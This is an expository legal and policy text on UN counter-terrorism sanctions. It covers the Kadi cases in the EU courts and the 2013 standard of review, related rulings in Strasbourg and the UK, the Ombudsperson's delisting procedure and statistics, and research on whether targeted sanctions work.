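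According to the Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), Kadi said that he could no longer manage his business, that the listing had damaged his reputation, and that he had never supported terrorism. Britain, the United States and Switzerland had also frozen his assets under national orders. When he wrote to the UN committee, it replied that it did not accept representations from individuals and that complaints about national measures belonged in the national courts. When he challenged the Treasury's order in Britain, the government argued that he could not succeed unless he also overturned the EU regulation. In the EU courts, the institutions that had made the regulation said he should approach the committee, if necessary with Saudi Arabia's help.

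### Four judgments

Kadi brought his case in December 2001 before the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower of the EU's two main courts. It dismissed his claim in September 2005. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties, including the duty to carry out Security Council decisions, prevail over its duties under any other treaty. The EU is not a UN member, but the court reasoned that EU states could not escape their Charter duties by signing a treaty among themselves. The EU also had no discretion over the names, so striking down Kadi's freeze for violating his rights would in effect mean ruling that the Security Council had violated them. The court held that it had no power to do so.

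The court's one exception was that it could check whether the Council had respected peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), the few rules of international law that no state or UN body may set aside, such as the ban on torture. It found no breach, because in its view only an arbitrary deprivation of property could violate such a norm, and this freeze was temporary, left Kadi the owner of his assets and allowed payments for food and rent. The court also held that the EU did not have to hear him, because nothing he said could have changed the EU's decision.

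The European Court of Justice recorded that both sides objected to the exception on appeal. Kadi argued that if Security Council resolutions were immune from review, there was no logical room for an exception. France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed that the position was inconsistent, but concluded that there should be no review at all. They also pointed out that the rights to property and to a fair hearing have accepted limits, so these rights can hardly be rules that allow no departure.

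The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed the decision on 3 September 2008. In *September 2008 ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008), the court held that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights. It accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before the first freeze. But the EU had to give him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards and let him respond, and it had done neither. It had also given the court no evidence to review. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to the Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish body included in the listing of the Somali money transfer network.

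The ruling was procedural. The judges said the freeze might still prove justified on the merits, and they left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes. In October the committee released its narrative summary, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, passed it on to Kadi and gave him nineteen days to comment. He sent documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him, and asked to see the evidence. The Commission relisted him on 28 November, backdating the measure to May 2002. It told him that it did not have to disclose any evidence and that criminal cases required a different standard of proof.

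Kadi sued again, and in September 2010 the General Court annulled the new measure. *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds* (General Court of the European Union, 2010) describes the measure as an unjustified restriction of his property rights. The court now required "a full and rigorous review", in the words of the Council Legal Service's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), including a review of the evidence behind the reasons. The Commission had asked the judges to look only for obvious errors. They replied that this would be a "simulacrum" of review, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (Bot, 2013), which advised the Court of Justice before its final ruling. The judges also found that the Commission had heard Kadi only as a formality, because it considered itself bound by the committee's decisions, and they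 asked whether a freeze that had lasted almost ten years could still be called temporary.

The Commission, the EU Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the United Kingdom appealed, with the support of thirteen other member states. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals because nobody had substantiated the committee's reasons for listing Kadi. But it corrected the General Court by holding that the EU had not breached Kadi's rights merely by failing to hand over evidence it had never received, and that most of the committee's reasons were specific enough for him to answer.

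By then the freeze was over. The UN committee had delisted Kadi on 5 October 2012, after the Ombudsperson examined his request, and the EU had also removed his name. The judgment could still help him, because an annulment treats the listing as if it had never existed. The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) explains that finding a listing unlawful can restore a person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation.

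### The 2013 test

The Court of Justice set out duties for the EU authority that puts a name on the list, or keeps it there:

- It must give the person at least the UN committee's summary of reasons. For a first listing it may do this afterwards, but it must do so before deciding to keep someone on the list.
- It must let him respond, and must examine his response and any evidence "carefully and impartially". Where necessary, it should ask the committee for more information, and through the committee the state that proposed the name.
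- It must state individual, specific and concrete reasons for the freeze.

If the person sues, the court checks whether the authority followed this procedure and then examines the reasons themselves:

- Each reason must be detailed and specific enough for him to contest.
- The authority must show that the reason is well founded. It need not produce everything it has, but what it produces must support the allegation.
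- If it produces nothing, the court decides on the summary, the person's reply and the authority's answer to that reply. It disregards any reason that this material does not establish.
- The listing stands if at least one reason is specific, substantiated and sufficient on its own. Otherwise the court annuls it.

The authority thus bears the burden of proof. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed in its press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) that a listed person does not have to prove a negative. The authority may still list someone on suspicion if it can show that the suspicion is justified.

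The authority cannot refuse to show evidence to the judges because it is secret, but it may ask them not to pass it on to the listed person. The judges decide whether security or foreign relations require this. If they decide that secrecy is not needed, the authority can disclose all or part of the material, and the court decides the case without whatever the authority still withholds. If they decide that secrecy is needed, they may use the material and can consider giving the person a summary. They must then assess how far his inability to respond weakens the material as evidence. Suppose an informant claims that a man handed over cash in Sarajevo on a certain day. If the man never learns the date, he cannot show that he was in Jeddah that day, and the judges should give the claim less weight.

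The EU may have little to disclose under these rules. UN resolutions do not require the committee to send it anything beyond the summary, and in Kadi's case the Commission had received nothing else. Whether a contested UN listing survives in the EU may therefore depend on whether the state that proposed it, often the United States, will share its evidence.

### The allegations against Kadi

The committee's summary made five allegations, and the European Court of Justice took them one at a time.

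Kadi had helped found a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, and had directed its activities. The committee said that the foundation had worked under the umbrella of Makhtab al-Khidamat, a predecessor of Al-Qaida co-founded by bin Laden, and had joined Al-Qaida after June 2001. Kadi admitted his role but said that the charity mainly relieved famine, particularly in Sudan, and produced documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission replied that a foundation could stop its activities, continue to exist in law, and later join Al-Qaida. That is possible, but the Commission had no evidence that it had happened. The court found the allegation specific but unsubstantiated.

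In 1992 Kadi hired Shafiq al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices. Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan, had recommended him. The committee alleged that al-Ayadi was then working under agreements with bin Laden. Kadi agreed that he had hired al-Ayadi, but said it was to help refugees from the Balkan wars and that he had had no reason to suspect either man. The UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The Commission argued that all three belonged to one network and that it made no difference what Kadi knew about al-Ayadi's other connections. The court accepted that this material might have justified first listing Kadi in 2002, but found that it could not on its own justify keeping him listed in 2008, sixteen years after the appointment.

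The court did not decide whether Kadi's ignorance would have been a defence, so a supplier who did not know whom he was dealing with cannot rely on this judgment for that defence. But he can argue that one old transaction is no longer enough to keep him on the list.

In 1995 Talad Fuad Kassem, who led the militant group Al-Gama'at al-Islamiyya, supposedly said that the foundation had given money and logistical help to Islamist fighters in Bosnia. The committee also linked the foundation to arms trafficking from Albania. Kadi said he did not know Kassem and had never supported the fighters. The Commission treated Kassem's alleged statement as partial corroboration of its case, but the court could not check whether he had made it or whether it was true, and so disregarded it.

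One reason given for listing Kadi was that he had been a major shareholder in Depositna Banka, a Sarajevo bank where planning sessions for an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have" taken place. Kadi said he had invested for commercial reasons after the 1995 peace agreement. He cited reports by auditors and by an analyst working for a Swiss magistrate, none of which suggested that the bank had financed terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities would surely have questioned him if they had suspected such a plot. The General Court had considered "may have" too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a listing can rest on suspicion, but it found no evidence to support this suspicion.

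The committee claimed that several of Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists or put extremists in charge of company funds, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for up to five of those firms. This was arguably the most serious allegation, since it described money going in both directions. It was also the only one that failed for vagueness. The summary did not name the firms or the extremists and gave no dates, so Kadi could not tell which accounts he needed to produce.

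The European rulings did not amount to an acquittal, since the judges ruled on the evidence they had been given, which did not include the American file. In March 2012 a federal judge in Washington, who could read the classified record, upheld the separate American designation under a standard of review that deferred heavily to the government. The US Treasury kept Kadi on its own list until November 2014. The European and American courts reached opposite results, but they saw different evidence and applied different legal tests. The public record does not show whether the American file would have met the European test.

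### Whether judges should look behind a UN listing

The argument for the 2013 test starts from the premise that a freeze seriously restricts a person's rights. The EU may not impose such a restriction unless the person can contest the grounds before an independent court. The UN has no such court, so the EU's courts must hear the challenge, and they cannot do so properly without checking the facts. Governments objected to each step of this argument.

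They first disputed how serious the restriction was, because the freeze was meant to be preventive. Bot asked why a preventive freeze should end before the threat does. The court agreed that the measures were preventive but said that they still disrupt a person's work and family life and expose him to public suspicion, and that these effects grow the longer the measures last. This seems right, since a listed person needs a chance to correct a mistake however the law classifies the freeze.

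The objection based on Article 103 is harder to answer, because the EU's treaties are international agreements and the UN Charter expressly takes priority over those. The European Court of Justice replied that the Charter leaves states free to choose how to carry out resolutions in their own legal systems. Within the EU's system, it said, the Charter might rank above ordinary legislation, but not above the treaties' founding principles, which include fundamental rights. The EU treaty contained a clause protecting member states' duties under earlier agreements. The judges accepted that this clause could excuse departures from some treaty rules, such as those on trade, but not from human rights.

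Governments also cited a recent decision by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU body. That court had declined to review the actions of international forces under UN authority in Kosovo. The EU judges in Luxembourg replied that those actions were attributable to the UN, whereas this regulation was the EU's own.

These replies settle the matter within EU law, but they do not remove the conflict in international law. If an EU court annuls a listing that the UN keeps in force, the Charter still requires member states to freeze the person's assets, but EU law no longer allows the EU to do it for them. The EU Council complained that this put member states in an impossible position. The court answered that the resolution remains binding internationally, which is correct but leaves open how a finance ministry should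 act. The conflict never had to be resolved in Kadi's case, because the first annulment allowed three months for a replacement and the UN delisted him before the appeal against the second was decided.

Governments also argued before the Court of First Instance that the list is effective only if every country enforces it, because money will move to any country that drops a name. Kadi's lawyers replied that reviewing a regulation leaves the Security Council's authority intact, and that the EU and the UN could exchange the information they needed. The Commission had not asked for it. The governments' objection is strongest when a listing is well founded but the proposing state will not reveal its source, because a real financier could then recover his European accounts. But officials and banks have more reason to enforce a list if they believe it is accurate. According to Bot, the first Ombudsperson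 acknowledged that the 2008 judgment had led to the creation of her office, which Bot thought had considerably improved the quality of the list.

Bot made the most careful case for lighter review. He agreed that the EU's courts could review the regulation, and he wanted them to be strict about procedure, checking that the person had received adequate reasons and that the Commission had properly considered his reply. On the facts, however, he thought they should presume that the committee was right and intervene only if there was a manifest error. He argued that freezes are preventive, that the Charter gives primary responsibility for peace and security to the Security Council, and that judges must balance rights against the needs of counter-terrorism. He added that choosing whom to list is partly a political decision and that the UN had improved its procedures. He feared that states would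 give the committee less intelligence if it might have to pass the material to the EU, and that the UN's own decisions would get worse as a result.

The court rejected the presumption because the UN procedure, even as improved, did not provide effective judicial protection. Bot relied heavily on the Ombudsperson, but the Security Council created that office in December 2009, a year after the EU had relisted Kadi. The UN had also removed Kadi from its list five months before Bot advised the court to uphold the relisting. The removal does not show that the 2008 decision was wrong, since the grounds for a listing can weaken over time. But Bot's test would have required so little that Kadi would have lost even though the Commission had no evidence for any of the five allegations.

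Bot's argument from politics also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Although the decision to fight Al-Qaida by freezing assets is political, whether a charity had closed by 1998 is a factual question of a kind that judges decide all the time. His concern about intelligence is more persuasive. The court's rules protect secret evidence from disclosure to the listed person, but a foreign government may not want to show it to judges in Luxembourg either, and may prefer to lose the listing.

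### How other courts dealt with the same conflict

In October 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, an expert body whose findings are not binding as a court judgment is, considered the case of Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck. Belgium had proposed the couple for the UN list soon after opening a criminal investigation, which ended without charges. A Belgian court ordered the government to ask for their removal, but the sanctions committee refused the request. The experts said they could not review the Security Council's decisions but could review Belgium's actions. They found that Belgium had violated the couple's freedom of movement and unlawfully attacked their honour and reputation by proposing their names before finishing its investigation. The sanctions committee delisted them in 2009. A complaint of this kind works only against the state that proposed the name, and only if the listed person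 knows which state that was.

In January 2010, in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, the UK Supreme Court relied on domestic law to strike down the ministerial order that froze assets under resolution 1373 and the central part of the order for the UN list. The government had made both orders under a 1946 Act that let it do what was "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions. The judges held that such general words did not allow ministers to override basic rights, including access to a court, and that only Parliament could do so, using clear terms. Within two weeks Parliament had passed emergency legislation to restore the resolution 1373 freezes, and the EU regulation continued to cover people on the UN list, so the ruling changed who had to authorise the freezes more than it changed the position of those under them.

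The European Court of Human Rights took a third approach in *Nada v Switzerland* (2012). Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. Because Switzerland applied the UN travel ban, he could not leave the enclave, even to see doctors elsewhere in Italy. Swiss prosecutors had closed their investigation of him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but Switzerland did not inform the sanctions committee until 2009. The court found that Switzerland had some latitude in applying the resolution but had not used it to take account of his situation. It held that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy.

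*Al-Dulimi v Switzerland* (2016) concerned a different sanctions regime. Switzerland had frozen the assets of a man whom the UN identified as a former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, and planned to confiscate them and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. The Swiss courts had refused to examine whether he belonged on the list. The European Court of Human Rights held that, unless a resolution clearly excludes judicial scrutiny, national courts must at least be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary.

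In both Swiss cases the judges read the resolutions as leaving room for human rights, and so avoided deciding whether the Charter outranks the Convention. This approach defers more to the Security Council than Luxembourg's does, but the Council could rule out such a reading with explicit wording. It also gives listed people less protection, because a court that looks only for arbitrariness might accept a listing that an EU court would annul for lack of proof.

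### The law today

The 2013 test still applies in the EU, including to sanctions that the EU imposes on its own initiative, such as those over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The EU compiles the evidence for these sanctions itself, so it cannot attribute gaps in the evidence to a UN committee's failure to provide it. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the first year of listings of the Russian bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman because the EU had not sufficiently substantiated any of its reasons for listing them.

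Both men stayed under sanctions, however, because the EU had renewed their listings in later measures that the judgment did not cover. The EU can also change what it has to prove by changing its listing criteria. In June 2023 it widened them to cover leading businesspeople operating in Russia, whether or not they supported the government. This made it easier to show that a listing has a factual basis, because it is much easier to prove that someone runs a large company than that he helps a regime.

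The Strasbourg rule against arbitrary listings applies more widely, in all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. In Britain, which has left the EU, a person on the UN list can ask the government to seek his removal and challenge a refusal in court. The Supreme Court held in July 2025 that, for Britain's own sanctions, judges must assess for themselves whether a freeze is proportionate, while giving considerable weight to ministers' views. It voted four to one to uphold the freeze on Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with ties to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich.

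None of these courts can take a name off the UN list. Even a person who wins completely in Luxembourg regains access only to what he holds in the EU, and a bank in Dubai or Singapore must keep refusing him until the committee removes his name.

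## The Ombudsperson and how names come off the list

The first people on the list, in 2000, had no way to ask for removal. In *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) quote a senior UN official on those years: "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had assumed they would be listing political figures, who could expect less protection than private citizens.

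### From no review to a recommendation

From 2002, a listed person could ask the government of the country where he lived or held citizenship to take up his case with the state that had proposed his name. If both governments agreed, they could ask the committee or the Council to review the listing. This was of little use to someone whose own government did not want to help him.

In December 2006, while Kadi's first case was on appeal, the Council adopted resolution 1730 and created the focal point, an office in the UN secretariat that listed people could write to directly. The focal point checked whether repeat requests contained anything new, but did not otherwise judge requests before forwarding them to the committee, which still decided by consensus.

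Kadi's victory in Luxembourg in 2008 put the Council under pressure to offer more. In December 2009 it adopted resolution 1904, which created the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for this one list. A court was "never in the cards", according to Lang (2021) in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post of Ombudsperson in 2010. She could question governments and meet the petitioner (the listed person asking for removal), but at first she could only set out the arguments for the committee, where a single member could still block a removal.

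Resolution 1989 of June 2011, which drew on Prost's proposals, let the Ombudsperson recommend whether a name should stay on the list and reversed the voting rule for removals. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members decide to keep them. A member that disagrees can ask the chair to refer the matter to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The Council then has 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force in the meantime. As Biersteker and van den Herik point out, neither the committee nor the Council has ever overturned a recommendation.

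If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays. A committee member can still propose the removal itself, but then needs everyone's agreement.

Names also come off without the Ombudsperson. Since 2011, a request from the state that proposed the listing has had the same force as an Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name, so it succeeds unless all fifteen members oppose it or the matter goes to the Council. Requests from other states need consensus. The Council can also remove a name by resolution, as it did for Syria's president.

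### A request from start to finish

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson to explain why he should not be on the list. He does not need a lawyer, although petitioners in 64 of the first 112 cases had one. Companies and charities can apply too, but individuals acting alone filed 104 of those 112 requests. The Ombudsperson sends back a repeat request unless it contains additional information.

Once the Ombudsperson accepts a request and sends it to the committee, the Ombudsperson has four months to gather information, which can be extended by two. The Ombudsperson writes to the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home country and any other government that may have relevant information, and asks for facts and supporting documents. The Monitoring Team contributes the information it has, and the Ombudsperson's staff search public sources. If the states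 that proposed the name do not oppose its removal, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

The Ombudsperson then has two months of dialogue with the petitioner, which she or he can extend by another two. During this time the petitioner can answer the case against him. The Ombudsperson normally travels to interview him, and often meets the local authorities on the same trip. Richard Malanjum, who became the fourth Ombudsperson after almost three decades as a judge in Malaysia, regarded these interviews as critical for assessing a petitioner's credibility and state of mind (Malanjum, 2022, *Open Briefing to Member States*). In one recent case, security conditions ruled out direct contact with the petitioner, so Malanjum spoke to a relative and a lawyer who had filed the request on the man's behalf.

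The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, which analyses the information and ends with a recommendation. Translators put it into the UN's six official languages, and it goes to the committee. Since June 2024 it has also gone immediately to the states that supplied information, the state that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home country. The Ombudsperson presents the report at a committee meeting. Other governments that took part may attend and give their views, but they leave before the committee deliberates.

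After the decision, the petitioner receives a copy of the report with sensitive passages removed. Until 2024 he got only a summary. The public never sees the report, and the UN names a petitioner only if he comes off the list.

Removal from the list ends the legal duty to freeze a person's assets, but it may not restore their bank account. Biersteker and van den Herik note that private firms may still count an old listing against someone when assessing risk.

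### Lionel Dumont's fourteen months

Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman who had fought in Bosnia in the 1990s, belonged to a gang that committed armed robberies around Roubaix in northern France in 1996. The committee listed him in 2003, and a French court later sentenced him to a long prison term. *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (Malanjum, 2025), the Ombudsperson's report, gives the dates of his request.

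| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2023 | The Ombudsperson sends the request to the committee | |
| 28 June 2024 | Information gathering ends | Six months |
| 28 October 2024 | The Ombudsperson submits his report | Four months |
| 23 December 2024 | He presents it to the committee | Eight weeks |
| 21 February 2025 | The committee removes Dumont | 60 days |
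| 19 March 2025 | Dumont receives formal notice and the edited report | Almost four weeks |

The first two stages each took the longest time the rules normally allow. The removal came exactly 60 days after the presentation, the point at which a recommendation takes effect automatically, which suggests that the committee let the period run out. The committee had no chair at the time. The President of the Security Council sent out the notice of removal instead, according to the United Nations (2025).

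In three other cases from the same period, the committee confirmed the listing on the day Malanjum presented his report, so a petitioner who should come off the list waits about two months longer for the result than one who should stay on it. The delay gives members time to object or take the case to the Council.

The UN Security Council announced Dumont's removal in a press release that cites his request and the Ombudsperson's report but gives no reasons. The removal does not imply that the committee was wrong to list him in 2003, because the Ombudsperson does not decide whether the original listing was right.

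### A reasonable and credible basis

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information today to give a "reasonable and credible basis" for keeping the person on the list. Prost worked out this standard of proof because the Council had not prescribed one, and her successors have kept it.

The standard, a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, is well below that of a criminal court, which must be sure that the defendant committed a particular offence. It arguably requires less than a civil court does, since a basis can be reasonable and credible even when another explanation is just as likely. But the information has to support the listing now. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, Malanjum (2024) said that he considered only what he had gathered during the request, and made no assumptions about what the committee might have seen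 when it listed the person.

He was not bound by the findings of national courts either. He looked at the evidence behind a judgment and weighed it against the petitioner's explanations and whatever else he had collected. Neither an acquittal nor a conviction by itself therefore decides whether a name is removed.

| | Criminal court | EU court under the 2013 *Kadi* test | Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
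| Question | Did the defendant commit this offence? | Was there a sound reason for the EU's decision? | Is there a sufficient basis for the listing today? |
| Standard | Beyond reasonable doubt, or its national equivalent | At least one specific, substantiated and sufficient reason | A reasonable and credible basis |
| Who has to supply evidence | The prosecution | The EU authority | Nobody; states are asked to help |
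| Secret evidence | Tightly restricted | Judges may use it, with allowance for what the person could not answer | The Ombudsperson may use it on the terms set by the state that supplied it |
| If the person wins | Acquittal | The EU freeze is void from the start | The sanctions end in every country, from that day |

Suppose a man who sent money to an ISIL cell in 2014 was convicted, served a prison sentence and then broke with the group. He might well lose a challenge in the EU courts in Luxembourg, because the EU had a sound reason to freeze his assets when it listed him. The Ombudsperson could still recommend taking him off the UN list if the evidence showed that he had really cut his ties.

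Someone who never supported Al-Qaida might prefer to win in the EU courts in Luxembourg for the sake of his reputation, because the Ombudsperson does not rule on whether the original listing was lawful.

The two tests are closer in how they treat a listing that nobody defends. Malanjum thought that once a petitioner had given his side, the governments concerned should respond with information beyond the narrative summary, or at least explain why the summary was still valid. If they do not, Malanjum may find that the evidence never showed a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL. An EU court would also disregard an allegation that the authorities could not substantiate.

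### The record

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 requests that had gone through the whole procedure. According to Malanjum, it had granted 72 and refused 33. The successful requests removed 67 people and 28 entities from the list, along with one duplicate entry for an entity already listed under another name. The committee had also delisted four people before the Ombudsperson finished their cases, and one petitioner had withdrawn.

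The UN Security Council announced that the committee granted another request on 9 June 2025, which brings the number granted to at least 73. This was almost certainly case 110, because only one other request was open in March and the Ombudsperson was due to keep gathering information on it until July.

Requests for removal from the list now succeed less often. The Ombudsperson's 2018 report counted 57 requests granted and 17 refused, a success rate of 77 per cent. Of the 31 requests decided between then and March 2025, the committee granted 15, or 48 per cent. If every petitioner had had the same chance of success, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The rate fell because Ombudspersons recommended removal less often, as the committee has never overturned a recommendation.

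There are several possible reasons. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, including many whom the committee listed on thin evidence in the months after September 2001. More recent listings may rest on stronger evidence. Governments may also be sharing more intelligence with the Ombudsperson than they did in the early years, and some petitioners are trying again after an earlier refusal. The people who have held the post since 2018 may also apply the standard more strictly than Prost did. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these matters.

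Fewer people are applying, too. The office had accepted 99 requests, or roughly nine a year, by 16 December 2021 (United Nations, 2021). It accepted only 13 more in the next three and a quarter years. Malanjum suspected that many listed people, and even their governments, did not know the procedure existed. He was especially concerned about South-East Asia, and spent part of 2024 explaining the procedure to officials and lawyers there.

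### Evidence that states keep back

In 2012 Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, criticised the Ombudsperson's lack of power to decide on removals or to compel states to provide information, according to the Charity & Security Network. The lack of power to decide on removals has mattered less in practice. Biersteker and van den Herik describe the procedure as an effective remedy in fact, though not in law, because the committee has so far accepted every recommendation the Ombudsperson has made.

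The second weakness, uneven cooperation with the Ombudsperson, affects ordinary cases. In the two cases that the committee decided between late March and late September 2024, seven states never replied to the Ombudsperson, according to Malanjum. Four others told him they had nothing to share. Some of the governments that had proposed listings sent detailed information, while others only stated their position. The Monitoring Team's contributions to the four cases then open were "not extensive". Cooperation seems to have improved over the next six months, when only one state failed to reply in the three cases decided.

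A government's silence can help a petitioner, because it leaves his account unanswered. But it can hurt him if the government holds a document that would clear him, such as a record showing that he was in prison when he was supposedly moving money. Silence can also lead to someone being wrongly removed from the list, if a government has good evidence against him and will not share it even in confidence.

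The Ombudsperson has signed agreements or arrangements on classified information with 22 partners to make sharing easier, and has one more for a single case. These set out in advance how the Ombudsperson may use a government's material and what may go into the report, but they do not oblige a government to share anything.

They also leave the petitioner at a disadvantage, since he may have to answer an allegation without knowing where it came from. The edited report he now receives is an improvement, but it arrives after the decision, so a refused petitioner can use it only to prepare another request.

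Malanjum proposed publishing edited reports when the petitioner had won. This would let lawyers and scholars see how the Ombudsperson reasons and whether similar cases are treated alike. He recognised that governments might share less if they expected publication, which is a serious drawback because the office depends on the information they volunteer. Publishing the legal reasoning without most of the facts might be a sensible compromise.

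Correcting the narrative summaries would be an easier reform. The Ombudsperson checks the summary against the evidence in every case, and Malanjum repeatedly asked that his findings be used to update it whenever a name stayed on the list. If it isn't updated, a petitioner who applies again may have to answer the same outdated allegations.

### Contracts, cash and a resignation

The Ombudsperson is supposed to be independent of every government and of the committee, but works as a consultant to the UN secretariat. In remarks to the committee published by the United Nations (2023), Malanjum, who held the post, said it had a fixed term in principle but was filled in practice through a series of contracts. Under UN rules, the department that administers such consultants can guide them and evaluate their performance. He thought anyone reading these rules would conclude that his office was "in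 fact, and law, under the control of the Executive".

A reviewer whose next contract depends on officials is in a weaker position than a judge who is hard to dismiss, even though the Council has said that the Ombudsperson must neither seek nor receive instructions from any government. Malanjum acknowledged that the secretariat had increasingly let him manage his own staff, and he did not claim that anyone there had tried to influence a recommendation. But he found it necessary to write that governments should not try to "influence or coax" him towards a result. The committee's acceptance of every recommendation does not resolve this concern, because any pressure would come before the recommendation was made.

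The UN's shortage of cash has made the arrangement more fragile. Malanjum reported in March 2025 that his contract had become less certain because it depended on approval of the budget. In one case the secretariat told him there was no money for his trip, so he cancelled interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and meetings with the authorities. The committee agreed to extend the dialogue by two months, the petitioner consented, and the trip went ahead once the money arrived.

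The dates show that this was case 110, which took almost twelve months to reach the committee when the normal maximum is ten. If case 110 also led to the June 2025 removal, the shortage kept someone under sanctions for up to two months longer than necessary. Malanjum did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but he did not want it to become a precedent. Slow translation was holding up other requests, including decisions on whether to accept them.

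On 4 March 2025 Malanjum resigned, with effect from 1 October. His report gives no reason. He said the long notice should allow the UN to appoint a successor without leaving the post empty. The committee approved an appointment that October.

Vacancies had caused problems before. The United Nations' *Letter dated 24 May 2018 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2018) records that the second Ombudsperson, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, left in August 2017 and that the Secretary-General did not appoint her successor, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, until the following May. The office has no deputy to take over during a vacancy. Even a prompt handover can affect a petitioner, because one Ombudsperson may interview him and another may present his case. Malanjum warned the petitioner in his newest case that this could happen. The case would normally have reached the report stage in September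 2025, but any extension would have left it to his successor.

### Other UN lists

Most people and organisations under UN sanctions cannot use the Ombudsperson. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 879 UN listings in 2025, of which 536, or 61 per cent, were on lists the Ombudsperson does not cover. These include the Taliban list and lists concerning nuclear proliferation and conflicts such as the wars in Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

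People on these lists still have to apply through the focal point. An application can work for someone with the right support. Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, applied with the backing of the Libyan government, and in October 2023 the committee for Libya lifted her travel ban, though her assets remain frozen.

In July 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2744 to strengthen the focal point. Under the new procedure, the focal point gathers information for up to four months, spends two months in dialogue with the petitioner and writes a report for the relevant committee. The report may not include an explicit recommendation, so each committee can still choose not to act. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, the Secretary-General had not yet appointed anyone to run the new procedure, largely because the permanent members disagreed.

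One reason for limiting the Ombudsperson to a single list was to avoid complicating peace negotiations. Mediators may want to offer a rebel commander removal from a list in return for a ceasefire, but an independent reviewer could remove him before he agreed to anything. This concern is reasonable for commanders but hardly applies to a trader whom a committee has mistaken for someone else. When some Council members discussed the matter informally in April 2022, most favoured extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list.

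Court cases suggest that the Ombudsperson's office is effective. Before it began work in 2010, courts had concluded 19 legal challenges to UN listings, 18 of which concerned the 1267 list. Biersteker and van den Herik found that all 13 challenges concluded between 2017 and 2023 came from people on other lists. They take this as a sign that the Ombudsperson works, and note that some courts now expect petitioners to go to the office first. Another reason for the change may be that many of the people with the strongest grounds for suing have already come off the list.

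One concern is that the weaker focal point could come to be seen as the UN's normal procedure, with the Ombudsperson as an exception for one list. If the Council ended the 1267 sanctions, the Ombudsperson's office would close too.

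## What it means for a listing to work: coercing, constraining and signalling

Whether a listing works depends on what the Security Council wanted from it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, distinguish three aims. Sanctions can coerce the target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it by raising its costs or forcing it to find new suppliers and methods. They can also signal to the target, and to anyone tempted to copy it, that it has broken a norm.

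Each aim needs its own measure of success. Coercion succeeds if the target does what the Council demanded, which the Taliban plainly did not. Constraint can succeed against someone who never gives in, so it should be judged by what he could no longer buy, move or pay for. A signal succeeds if other people understand the norm and treat the target as an outcast. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that some listed financiers of terrorism felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but that their neighbours shunned them.

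A single freeze can serve more than one aim. It coerces a donor if he stops giving because he wants his bank account back, and it constrains the group he supports if he wants to keep giving but cannot. Since 2002 the 1267 resolutions have demanded nothing from the people on the list, so constraint has been their main purpose. Yet *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) points out that officials, journalists and the public usually judge sanctions by whether they changed the target's behaviour.

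### Counting successes

The largest study of these three aims comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials who examined the UN's targeted sanctions from 1991 onwards. Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom paid for the work. The group published its first results in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012).

The researchers divided each set of sanctions into episodes, rather than scoring it as a single case, because the Council often changes what it wants. Its sanctions on Somalia, for example, began in 1992 with aims and targets that were irrelevant twenty years later. A new episode normally starts, under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook, when a new resolution changes the type of sanction, its target or its purpose, or when enforcement changes significantly. The 2012 results covered 56 episodes. The final dataset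 has 63, from 23 sets of sanctions, according to *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018).

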